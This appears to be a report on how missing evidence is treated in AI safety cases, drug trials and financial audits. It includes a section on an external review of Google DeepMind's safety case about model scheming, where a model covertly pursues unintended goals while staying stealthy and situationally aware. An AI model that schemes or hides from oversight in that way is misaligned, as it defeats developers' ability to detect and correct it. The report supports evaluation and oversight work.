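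The evidence also expires. The illustrative case allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools, and for some further training. Once developments exceed those allowances, the developer must prepare a new case. Lee and colleagues add that many companies build products on another firm's model, which may change without notice. Such a company could have complete test logs for a model it no longer uses.

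Feakins and colleagues think that much of this early work, including that of Buhl and colleagues, misunderstands the purpose of a safety case by presenting a system as safe because the developer found nothing wrong at release. Aerospace engineers base their safety cases on the decisions they made throughout development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the case before training and maintain it until they retire the system.

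This would increase the number of records a developer could lose. A developer can usually repeat a capability test, but it may be unable to reconstruct why it filtered its training data the way it did a year earlier. But a developer who begins the safety case early will know which logs to keep before running the tests. Ryan Greenblatt has objected that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering it. The Nimrod example suggests that either could be right, depending on whether the people writing the safety case are trying to find hazards or finish a document.

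Barrett and colleagues tried out an external review on a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both great stealth and awareness of its situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

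The published paper lacked much of what the reviewers needed, including a definition of "severe harm", any model of the system or its surroundings, and a full analysis of hazards. They noted that some of the missing material might exist unpublished. DeepMind said that the case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They filled several gaps themselves, for example by defining severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They wrote that closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing material.

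The evidence in the paper had gaps too. DeepMind supported the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm with what it labelled "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither formal threat modelling nor worked examples. They did find counterexamples that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

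The reviewers found that DeepMind's capability tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. A developer who had to respond could keep the first claim and look for better evidence for the second.

The reviewers judged DeepMind's paper by the standards for a release, though they could not establish whether the company had used it in a release decision or written it purely as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing it. If outsiders treat every gap in a voluntary safety case as a failure, other developers may decide not to publish theirs. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer with confidential evidence should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

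### What developers do when they cannot rule out a danger

Some AI companies have adopted a simpler rule for uncertain evidence. They set a threshold for a dangerous capability and apply stronger safeguards unless they can show that a model falls short of it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under the weaker AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

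In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which added protections against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring ASL-3, as it had been able to do for earlier models, though it had not determined that the model had crossed it. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2 because Anthropic could still rule this out.

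In July 2025, OpenAI similarly classified ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, although it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it applied the same reasoning to the cybersecurity capability of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

These rules resemble an absence-as-failure rule because missing evidence counts against the developer, but they are milder because the company can still release the model after adding safeguards. Under such a rule, the developer of the software-repair agent would assume that the agent could break into networks and would monitor it accordingly. This is a sensible response to lost logs if effective monitoring exists. In the 2025 decisions, both companies had safeguards they considered adequate, so caution did not prevent a release. The harder case is when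 a company cannot rule out the danger and has no adequate safeguards.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on.

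Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has separate chapters on industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic's own safety roadmap and its Risk Reports, and covers the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in an appendix. It includes procedures for publishing, redacting and externally reviewing the Risk Reports, which makes them closer to safety cases than a list of thresholds was. The reports may let Anthropic weigh inconclusive evidence more thoughtfully than a fixed trigger would, but they also leave more to the company's judgement.

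Google DeepMind's approach includes a default in the developer's favour. Barrett and colleagues report that the company tests models at regular intervals against "alert thresholds" set below the dangerous level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next round of tests is also below the dangerous level. An untested model therefore counts as passing until that round. This is reasonable if capabilities grow slowly enough between tests, but the developer is trying to increase them.

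The burden has shifted to the developer most clearly at Anthropic, and mainly for the hardest case. In its 2025 decisions, the company applied safeguards when evidence was inconclusive, but it no longer promises unconditionally to stop if it cannot supply them. Its policy is also voluntary, so an outside reviewer who finds a gap in a Risk Report can only criticise the release, whereas a regulator who finds one in an offshore platform's safety case can keep the platform from operating.

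## How drug regulators treat missing data

Like offshore safety regulators, drug regulators can withhold permission until a company supplies the evidence. They have also spent decades working out how to handle studies with some results missing, which they treat very differently from a failure to submit any evidence.

### The sponsor's burden

Under a 1938 American law, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened. Congress reversed that default in 1962. Since then, according to a history published by the FDA, the agency has had to approve a new drug before it can go on sale.

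The company applying for approval, called the sponsor, must supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The legal definition, quoted in FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), requires adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the claimed effect.

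The rule for safety is similar. Under the eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA* (new drug application), the FDA may refuse to approve a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. The agency therefore doesn't need evidence of harm to reject an application without enough safety data. It can also decline to begin a review, although the eCFR says it must give its reasons in writing.

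For decades the FDA usually expected two good trials. The June 2026 draft guidance focuses on a single trial supported by other "confirmatory evidence", such as trials of the same drug in a related disease. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests this could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. The shift would be limited because the sponsor would still have to supply the first trial and the confirmatory evidence. A sponsor with one trial has no second result to rely on if patients in the first are lost to follow-up. The draft therefore calls for comprehensive follow-up and minimal missing data in the trial if the confirmatory evidence comes only from early-phase studies.

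The burden of proof on a company is much lighter once its drug is on sale. The FDA lets companies complete some studies after approval, and Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found many of them behind schedule or overdue. A missing study delays the company's revenue before approval, but afterwards the company can keep selling the drug while patients and doctors wait for the results.

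### When patients leave a trial

In a typical drug trial, researchers assign patients at random to the drug or to a control group, and some patients leave before anyone measures the result. *Missing Data in Randomized Clinical Trials for Weight Loss* pooled 121 articles published between 2000 and 2006 and estimated that 37% of patients dropped out within a year. A regulator who rejected every trial with missing results would have approved very few obesity drugs.

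The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Missing Data in Confirmatory Clinical Trials* (2010) sets no maximum for missing values. However, it bars sponsors from simply ignoring them and requires approval to rest on an analysis that excludes any important bias in the drug's favour. A sponsor can therefore win approval despite missing data, but it has to show that the missing data did not produce the favourable result.

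One simple method is to count every patient who left as a treatment failure. This sounds strict, but whether it is depends on who left. Consider two invented trials with 200 patients in each group:

| | Trial A, drug | Trial A, placebo | Trial B, drug | Trial B, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left early | 60 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Recovered, among those who stayed | 84 of 140 (60%) | 72 of 180 (40%) | 95 of 190 (50%) | 65 of 130 (50%) |
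| Recovery rate if all who left count as failures | 42% | 36% | 47.5% | 32.5% |
| Recovery rate in the worst case for the drug | 42% | 46% | 47.5% | 67.5% |

Suppose, in both trials, the patients who left would have recovered at the same rate as those who stayed. The drug in Trial A then has a real advantage of 20 percentage points. Counting the missing patients as failures shrinks this to six points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size, so a good drug would probably be rejected.

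The drug in Trial B is useless, but many patients in the placebo group guessed they were taking a placebo and left to try something else. Counting them as failures gives the drug a statistically significant advantage of 15 points. A regulator who chose this rule to be cautious could approve a useless drug.

The rule penalises whichever group has more missing patients. An analysis that always disadvantages the drug must treat the groups differently. The EMA's worst-case analysis does this by counting missing patients as failures if they took the drug and as successes if they were in the control group. The drug then trails by four points in Trial A and by 20 in Trial B. A result that remains favourable under this analysis is very convincing, but many useful drugs would fail it, so the EMA suggests it as a check on the main result.

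Counting dropouts as failures can still be the right choice. If the 60 patients in Trial A left because the drug made them ill, it failed them in practice, and 42% fairly describes the share of patients it helped. The EMA considers it normal to count early withdrawals as failures when each patient either responds or doesn't. It adds that this may be the most meaningful analysis when too much data is missing for any statistical model to be reliable.

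### Filling in the missing values

Most of the obesity trials used a method called last observation carried forward. If a patient left after two months, the analysts used the two-month weight as the final result. The method is easy to apply, but it assumes that nothing would have changed after the patient left.

Assuming that patients' scores stay the same after they leave a trial can favour a harmful drug when the disease gets worse over time. Suppose Alzheimer's patients start with a score of 20 on a memory test, lose half a point a month, and end the year at 14. The drug has no effect on memory, but its side effects cause 40% of patients to leave after two months, when their scores are still 19. Only 10% of the placebo group leave at that point. Carrying the last scores forward produces averages of 16 for the drug and 14.5 for the placebo. The drug appears to protect memory because more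 of the patients taking it left before most of their decline.

In depression, where patients tend to improve without treatment, carrying forward each patient's last score can work against the drug, because patients who leave early keep their poor scores even if they would later have recovered. The EMA therefore considers this method inappropriate in Alzheimer's disease but possibly acceptable in depression, if more patients leave the drug group than the comparison group and they leave earlier. For chronic pain, it suggests that analysts might assign patients who stop treatment their original pain score, because the benefit probably ends with the treatment.

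These methods share a further problem. They replace each missing result with one number and then treat that number as if somebody had measured it. Multiple imputation is a way to keep the uncertainty. The analyst builds a statistical model from the patients with known results and uses it to draw a plausible value for each missing one. Repeating this produces, say, 20 complete copies of the dataset with different values in the gaps. The analyst estimates the drug's effect in each copy and averages the estimates. The variance of that average is

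T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where W is the average variance within a copy, B is the variance of the estimates between copies, and m is the number of copies. If the standard error within each copy is five points and the 20 estimates have a standard deviation of three, T is 25 + 1.05 × 9, or about 34.5. The combined standard error is then 5.9 points. An advantage of 11 points would be statistically significant with a standard error of five, but not with one of 5.9.

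*Pragmatic Trial Design to Compare Real-world Effectiveness of Different Treatments*, a European consensus on bowel-disease trials, prefers multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values instead of one, for trials that follow ordinary care, where patients often switch treatments. But multiple imputation usually assumes that patients who left resemble patients with similar records who stayed. If patients left because their condition had just worsened and nobody recorded it, the imputed values will be too optimistic. The EMA does not accept that assumption as a complete solution because nobody can verify it.

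A tipping-point analysis instead finds how different the missing patients would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the 20 missing placebo patients in Trial A recovered at the same 40% rate as the rest of their group. The drug's advantage is then significant if at least 16 of the 60 missing drug patients (27%) recovered. That is below even the placebo group's rate, so the result is fairly robust unless the drug harmed the people who left. In Trial B, suppose half of the ten missing drug patients recovered. The drug's apparent advantage then stops being significant if just 16 of the 70 missing placebo patients (23%) recovered. Half of the placebo patients who stayed recovered, so a reviewer should have little trouble rejecting Trial B.

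### The 2010 panel and the signs of a ruined trial

*Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* says the FDA commissioned the National Research Council's 2010 report because weak methods for handling missing data were so common, and it credits the report with improving practice. The report's final chapter, the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, puts preventing missing data first because every statistical remedy requires assumptions that nobody can check.

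People tend to confuse a patient stopping the drug, which is often unavoidable, with researchers no longer collecting that patient's results, which is usually avoidable. Much of the panel's advice on preventing missing data is based on separating the two. It wants researchers to keep measuring patients who have stopped treatment, unless there is a compelling reason not to. Researchers had rarely followed up patients who dropped out of the study itself, but the panel recommends following up all of them, or a random sample, as long as they have not withdrawn consent.

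The panel also asks sponsors to estimate in the protocol, before the trial begins, how much data will be missing, explain how the analysts will handle it and set a minimum rate of completeness based on what similar trials have achieved. Sponsors shouldn't rely mainly on methods that fill each gap with a single value, such as carrying the last observation forward, unless they can justify the assumptions scientifically. They must also report sensitivity analyses, which show how the result changes under other assumptions about the missing data.

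The panel admitted that it is hard to say exactly when missing data have ruined a trial, but it listed six signs:

- The share of missing data is two to three times the difference in success rates between the groups.
- One group is missing more data than the other.
- Nobody recorded why the data are missing.
- There is no other information from which to make a plausible adjustment.
- The benefit is so small that the missing data could easily reverse it.
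- The analysis ignores the uncertainty that the missing data create.

Trials A and B both show the second sign, but that doesn't mean both results are wrong. The tipping-point analysis gives good reason to trust A more than B. The panel set no percentage of missing data at which a regulator must reject a trial, and it listed acceptable rates as a subject for more research.

The EMA guideline, which took effect in 2011, adds two restrictions. Several analyses that share the same assumption are not a proper sensitivity check, even if their results agree closely. Sponsors may use unplanned analyses to test whether a favourable result holds up, but not to rescue a failed trial. Otherwise, a sponsor could try different ways of handling the missing data until one gave a favourable result.

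*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a widely used checklist for reporting trials, says that researchers still do a poor job of reporting missing data and how they handled it.

### Deciding what counts as missing

Some disputes about missing data are really about which question a trial should answer. Suppose a patient in a pain trial takes an extra painkiller and then reports a low pain score. The researchers have the score, but it may reflect the extra painkiller rather than the drug under test.

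The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on standards, addressed this in an addendum called E9(R1), which the FDA adopted in 2021. It requires researchers to define an estimand, a precise statement of the treatment effect they want to measure. They must then say how they will handle "intercurrent events", such as taking another painkiller, that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. The addendum describes five strategies, and three of them show how much the choice matters:

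| Question about the drug | What happens to the patient's score |
|---|---|
| How do patients fare if doctors prescribe it, whatever else they take? | The analysts use it |
| How many patients get relief without additional painkillers? | The patient counts as a failure |
| How much relief would it give if no other painkiller were available? | The analysts replace it with an estimate |

Under the addendum, data are missing if they would have helped answer the chosen question but nobody collected them. Counting a patient as a failure can therefore be part of the definition of success that the sponsor sets in advance, rather than a guess about a lost result. This defends the practice better than a general claim that it is cautious.

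The framework is harder to apply than to explain. ISCTM's *Estimands and Missing Data Working Group* (2026), whose members work on trials of drugs for the brain and nervous system, reported in the minutes of a February 2026 meeting that people understand the concept well. But it added that clinicians may not engage with it when statisticians don't explain how an estimand relates to the medical question.

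The FDA's 2026 draft also uses estimands. Under the draft, even a randomised, placebo-controlled trial may no longer count as adequate and well-controlled if many participants drop out and the missing data create serious concerns about bias. A trial that fails this standard contributes nothing to substantial evidence, so a sponsor with no other trial is in the same position as one that submitted no trials.

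### Unreliable and withheld records

Statistical methods for missing data assume that the remaining data are genuine and that the regulator can inspect them. Different rules apply when a sponsor withholds records or someone falsifies them.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires a company applying for drug approval to include reports of every investigation of the drug that it sponsored. The FDA may refuse to approve the drug if the company omits one without explanation, so a company can't submit only its best trials and leave out the rest. The FDA may also refuse approval if the company doesn't give inspectors an adequate opportunity to examine relevant records.

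A harsher rule covers factories. Under section 501(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2012, a drug is legally "adulterated", and therefore illegal to sell, if the owner of the place that made or stored it delays, denies, limits or refuses an inspection. The FDA has to prove that the owner did so, but not that anything is wrong with the drug. The rule works as a penalty, like the issue preclusion that Nance described.

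Companies often hire contractors to run their studies, but the FDA holds the sponsor responsible for the data, according to its *Notifications on Data Integrity*. In March 2025, the agency announced that it had found significant problems at Raptim Research, an Indian contractor that ran bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic drug behaves like the original (FDA, 2025). ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Finds Significant Bioequivalence Concerns in Raptim Studies* reports that the FDA had inspected Raptim between 2019 and 2023 and concluded that the firm had falsified data.

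The FDA stopped accepting any of Raptim's laboratory studies. If an approval depended on one, the sponsor had to repeat it at another site, and makers of generic drugs had 30 days to respond, according to *FDA uncovers 'significant' data integrity concerns at Indian CRO* (Eglovitch, 2025). The agency said it would consider the firm's studies in living subjects case by case. An honest sponsor could lose a sound study this way, but a regulator can't easily separate genuine results from false ones when the same firm produced both.

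In a post on a bioequivalence forum, Schütz quotes the FDA as telling Raptim that the agency wouldn't expect records to document how someone falsified data. A review of the firm's files was therefore not enough unless it also offered a valid scientific explanation for the anomalous results. This reasoning is sound, because a careful fraud is about as likely as an honest study to leave a clean file.

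Regulators can set a study aside without banning the drug. In an earlier case involving Synchron and another contractor, the FDA downgraded more than 100 generic applications to a rating of "not substitutable", according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*. The companies could no longer claim that their products were interchangeable with the originals, because that claim had rested on the suspect studies. An AI evaluator who strikes only the claims that depended on a missing reasoning trace does much the same.

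### Trial results that nobody posts

American law also requires many sponsors to post results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completing a trial. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be subject to this requirement had no results posted. On March 30, 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

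The agency said that sponsors often fail to disclose negative results. This is plausible and would make the missing results informative. But the estimate doesn't compare how often favourable and unfavourable trials go unreported. Some of the reminders may also have gone to sponsors whose submitted results had not yet passed a quality check.

Few sponsors have faced consequences. By April 2026 the FDA had issued 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. The agency's table, in *ClinicalTrials.gov*, lists no fine against any of the eight recipients of formal notices. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the FDA agreed to a campaign group's request to publish its preliminary notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion. The FDA has continued to send letters, including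 two in October to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

The penalties are modest at first. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* puts the fine at up to $10,000 for all the violations in a single proceeding, and the government can also withhold federal grants. The law allows daily fines if a violation continues for more than 30 days after a notice, but the threat of these fines has little effect if the FDA never imposes them.

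Europe has a similar problem. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for disclosure, asks in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* when a national regulator will first fine a company. In reply to other health groups, the European Medicines Regulatory Network promised to publish the number of trials with available results by the end of 2026 and said member states were considering further measures.

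The FDA is strict about a report missing from an application but lenient about one missing from a public website, probably largely because of what the sponsor wants. A company seeking approval has a strong reason to hand over its records. Once it has abandoned a drug, it wants nothing more from the regulator, and the only pressure to publish comes from penalties that the FDA has hardly used.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

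The most useful lesson for AI evaluators is to decide what a missing result means before running the test. Suppose a developer claims that its agent can't break into a protected network, and an evaluator tests the claim 200 times. The agent tries and fails in 150 tests, runs out of time in 30 and refuses in 20.

Counting the other 50 attempts as failures by the agent gives a success rate of zero in 200 and, by the rule of three, an upper bound of 1.5%. This favours the developer, because failure is the safe outcome in a test of a dangerous ability. To count missing results against the developer, an evaluator has to score them as successful break-ins, which gives a rate of 25%. The rule "missing means failed" is therefore ambiguous. The rule should be that a missing result counts against the claim, whatever the claim is.

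Neither figure is a good estimate, and the EMA's suggestion that analysts might use a different method for each reason for withdrawal fits this case well:

| Reason for the missing result | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|
| The agent ran out of time | Count it as a failed attempt if real attackers would face the same limit; otherwise extend a random sample of these attempts |
| The agent refused | Count it as safe if the claim is about what users can get the agent to do; treat it as missing if the claim is about what the agent is able to do |
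| The testing software crashed | Repeat the attempt and report both, after checking that the agent didn't cause the crash |

An estimand would help in interpreting refusals. A refusal is good evidence that the agent's safeguards work, but it reveals little about what the agent could do if someone removed them. The developer and the evaluator can avoid an argument later by agreeing beforehand whether to measure the safeguards or the agent's capability without them. They could also set a minimum share of usable attempts, as the 2010 panel recommended for trials, although they would have less past experience to base it on.

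Random assignment makes the two groups in a drug trial similar at the start, so a large difference in how many patients leave is a warning sign. This check is harder to apply to AI safety tests because many have only one group. An evaluator who sees 30 timeouts in 200 attempts has no placebo group to compare this with. Running an older model on the same tasks would provide a comparison, but it could reproduce the error in Trial B. If the claim is that the new model is better at repairing software, and the older one often times out because it is slow, counting timeouts as failures will exaggerate the improvement.

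Drugs also stay the same for much longer than AI systems do. The pill a patient takes five years after a trial should contain the same active ingredient as the pill in the trial, so it can be worth spending years completing the evidence. An AI developer may change the model or its safeguards within weeks, so test results go out of date sooner.

AI evaluators can often repeat a lost attempt, whereas drug researchers can't send a patient back to the start of a trial. Evaluators should therefore be less willing to fill gaps with statistical guesses, and should ask for a frozen copy of the model before they begin.

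## How financial auditing treats work that was not documented

Drug regulators read a sponsor's evidence themselves, but investors can't go through a company's invoices, so they rely on an auditor. This adds a second set of records that can go missing, the auditor's records of its own work. The company has to support the figures in its accounts, and the auditor has to be able to show that the audit took place. A lost invoice is a problem for the company, but if nobody recorded checking one, the auditor has a problem even if the company still has the invoice.

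### When a company cannot support its accounts

Suppose a wholesaler reports that it held $40 million of stock on December 31. Auditors normally watch a company count its stock, but this company didn't hire its auditor until March. The auditor can still count the goods at the end of March and work backwards. If the stock comes to $43 million, and since December the company has bought goods for $15 million and sold goods that cost it $12 million, then it held 43 − 15 + 12, or $40 million, on December 31.

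When a restriction prevents auditors from carrying out a procedure, the work they do instead is called an alternative procedure. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its interpretation *AI 23 ARM Amendment* mentions stock counts and letters asking customers to confirm their debts as two areas where auditors often face restrictions. If an alternative procedure satisfies the auditor, the scope of the work has no significant limitation and the report need not mention the matter.

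That suits investors, who want to know whether the stock existed and care little about how the auditor found out. But it also means a reader of a clean opinion can't tell how many records the auditor had to replace. An AI evaluator who reconstructs lost logs from a mail gateway should probably disclose it, because readers have much less reason to trust that method than a financial auditor's.

Now suppose the wholesaler has also lost its purchase and sales records for January to March. The auditor can't work backwards from the count, which is a scope limitation. The teaching slides *Auditors' Reports* sort the possible opinions by whether a problem is material, meaning large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts, and whether it is pervasive, meaning it undermines the accounts as a whole.

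| The auditor's problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot get the evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |
| Has evidence that the accounts break accounting rules | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |

Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, the standard on these opinions, an auditor who qualifies its opinion states that the accounts are fair "except for" the effects of a particular matter. In a disclaimer, the auditor states that it cannot express an opinion. If the wholesaler has $400 million of assets, the auditor would probably qualify its opinion over the $40 million of stock. If the wholesaler has $50 million of assets, most of them are in doubt and the auditor would probably disclaim.

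An auditor needs evidence that the accounts are wrong to issue an adverse opinion. Missing evidence is not enough, however much is missing. Financial auditing therefore separates a finding that the accounts are wrong from a finding that there is too little evidence to judge them, while a rule that treats missing evidence as failure would merge the two.

### What follows from a disclaimer

An auditor who disclaims an opinion takes no position on the accounts, but a company listed in the United States faces almost the same consequences as if it had failed the audit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires an annual report with audited accounts, and its staff do not accept a disclaimer, or an opinion qualified because of a scope limitation, as meeting that requirement. The company is then late with its filings, so it can lose access to the short form that established companies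 use to sell new securities, and its stock exchange can begin to delist it. Nasdaq generally gives a late company 60 days to submit a plan and can allow it up to 180 days from the original due date to file the overdue report.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion is only describing the evidence. The SEC's filing rule puts the burden of persuasion on the company, so a company that expects a disclaimer has good reason to file late and keep looking for its records.

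Without such a rule, disclaimers can recur for years, as they have at the U.S. Department of Defense. The department's inspector general disclaimed an opinion on its accounts for fiscal year 2018, the first year of department-wide audits, and for each of the next six years. By 2024 the department reported assets of about $4.1 trillion. Among other problems, it could not produce reliable records of the spare parts for its F-35 fighter aircraft, and contractors held many of those parts.

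Headlines usually report that the Pentagon "failed" its audit. Its bookkeeping was poor, but the auditors could not tell whether trillions of dollars had disappeared. The department has no shares to delist, and Congress still funds it, though lawmakers have set a deadline of the end of 2028 for a clean opinion. The Marine Corps, which is part of the department, obtained a clean opinion for 2023 after auditors visited bases to count equipment and ammunition. Its records had also been poor, but the auditors could count much of what they described, whereas an AI evaluator can't go back and check a run that left no trace.

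### The presumption that undocumented work was not done

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, and gave it the power to inspect audits. An inspector who arrives months after an audit depends on the working papers, in which the auditor records the tests, the evidence and the conclusions. The standard at the time left the quantity and content of these papers to the auditor's professional judgement.

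In November 2003 the Board proposed a stricter rule, adapted from California's Business and Professions Code, under which missing documentation would create a rebuttable presumption that the work had not been done. The California provision puts the burden of persuasion on the accountant, who must show it is more likely than not that the work was done. The ordinary presumption in American federal courts is weaker because it shifts only the burden of production.

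The Board received 38 comment letters. Its appendix to the final standard, PCAOB's *AS 1215*, describes three objections:

- **It would spill into court.** Lawyers suing an auditor elsewhere might treat the presumption as a rule of evidence, and commenters thought a professional standard should not decide for a court how much a piece of evidence is worth.
- **Nobody could rebut it.** The Board did not intend to accept an oral explanation alone. An auditor who had tested the stock and written nothing down might have no other evidence to offer.
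- **It would produce paper without quality.** Auditors might feel obliged to record every conversation and passing thought, at their clients' expense.

The Board responded to the first objection by removing the phrase "rebuttable presumption" from the standard it adopted in June 2004. It responded to the third by narrowing what auditors had to record. They must document their procedures and final conclusions, but not every interim conclusion or every conversation with managers or colleagues.

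The PCAOB barely changed its position on the second objection. Under the current text of its *AS 1215*, an auditor who learns after the file is complete that some of the work may not have been done must determine whether it was and, if so, demonstrate it with "persuasive other evidence". Oral explanation may clarify other written evidence but isn't persuasive by itself. The Board also changed "should" to "must" in the basic duty to document, so a missing record breaks the rules even if the auditor did the work perfectly.

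The commenters seem to have persuaded the Board on wording but not on the burden of proof. An auditor with an empty file still has to prove that the work was done, and the rule is stricter than the California presumption in one respect, because the Board has ruled out a kind of evidence in advance. This is harsh on an honest auditor with a good memory, but it is defensible because the auditor could easily have made the record, and an inspector has no way to tell whether the auditor's memory is accurate or self-serving.

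If the wholesaler's auditor cannot show that it counted the stock, the Board may treat the count as not done, but nobody concludes that the stock was missing. The auditor has to follow a separate standard on deficient audits, which may mean doing the work late. An AI regulator could draw the same limited conclusion. If an evaluator has no record of running a test, the regulator should disregard the test but not assume that the system would have failed it.

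### What the file has to contain

Under the standard, an audit record is sufficient if an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work can understand from the file what the auditors did and found, when they did the work, and who performed and reviewed it. The PCAOB took this test from government auditing, where outsiders had long reviewed finished audits.

Some of the detailed rules would transfer easily to AI. An auditor who checks a sample of invoices has to record which ones, for instance every 40th invoice starting with number 452, so that someone else can pull the same ones. An evaluator who reads 200 of 10,000 transcripts could record the selection in the same way. The Board also thinks that a signed-off list of planned steps should generally not be the only evidence that anyone carried them out. The developer in the earlier example, which had lost its logs but kept a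 spreadsheet of 200 failed break-ins, had little more evidence than such a list.

Auditors must also keep significant information that contradicts their conclusions. Without it, a file that contains only supporting evidence can look complete. The Board does allow auditors to leave out information that first seemed contradictory but turned out to be wrong or incomplete, provided they resolved the contradiction properly. This exception reduces clutter, but the auditor decides what counts as resolved. For AI tests, it would be safer to keep the odd result along with the explanation. A run that an engineer dismissed as a software fault may look different months later, as Anthropic found when it reread old transcripts.

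Naming a reviewer could be awkward for AI audits. If the Hugging Face investigators had kept a file to the PCAOB's standard, they would have had to identify which of the AI agents' analysis no person had reviewed.

### Seven years and fourteen days

Auditors must keep their papers for seven years after they release the report. They must finish all necessary procedures before the release, and then have a short period to assemble the final file. After that they may not delete anything, but they may add to the file if they record the date, the reason and the name of the person making the addition.

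The 2004 standard gave auditors 45 days to assemble their files, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 3* (2004). In May 2024 the Board cut this to 14 days. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024), the Board reasoned that electronic files take less time to assemble than paper ones, that inspections could start sooner, and that auditors would have a smaller "window of opportunity for improper alteration".

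The 14-day limit already applies to the largest firms, which issued audit reports on more than 100 companies in 2024, for fiscal years that began on or after December 15, 2024. For all other firms, it applies to fiscal years that began at least a year later, so many of them will first have to meet it in early 2027, when they report on 2026 accounts. Other amendments to the standard take effect on December 15, 2026, the same day as QC 1000, a new standard for audit firms' quality control. Prickett (2026), in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*, reports that the SEC approved late changes to QC 1000 in November without moving that date.

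A deadline of this kind would help AI evaluators, who often can't tell whether a developer tidied its records before or after a dispute began. If a developer had to seal the transcripts of a safety test within two weeks, it would need to explain any later changes.

### Auditors who altered their papers

Some auditors have responded to the documentation rules by adding to or altering their files after the audit. In 2011 the PCAOB disciplined a former Ernst & Young partner over working papers that the audit team had added and backdated shortly before an inspection. In 2016 Deloitte's Brazilian firm paid an $8 million penalty, then the PCAOB's largest, for issuing false audit reports on an airline, altering working papers before inspectors saw them, and then misleading investigators.

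The best-known case involved KPMG's American firm, which had been doing badly in inspections. Current and former PCAOB employees gave the firm confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff reviewed some of those audits and revised the work papers after the firm had already issued its reports. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams.

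These cases don't show how common alteration is, but they do show that a rule against empty files gives a firm a reason to fill them, especially when it knows which files will be inspected. Suppose inspectors examine one audit in 20. A firm that doesn't know which one would have to alter all 20 files to be sure of improving the one inspected, and 20 forgeries are much harder to hide than one. An AI auditor who wants a sample of logs should therefore choose it after the developer has sealed them all.

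The expected penalty matters too. According to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*, fines in the Board's auditing cases totaled $17.6 million in 2025, half the 2024 total but above the 2020 to 2024 average. These figures cover every kind of auditing violation.

### Whether stricter documentation improved audits

It is hard to say whether the documentation standard improved audits. American auditors became subject to inspections, new retention rules and audits of internal controls within a few years of one another, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the standard's effect.

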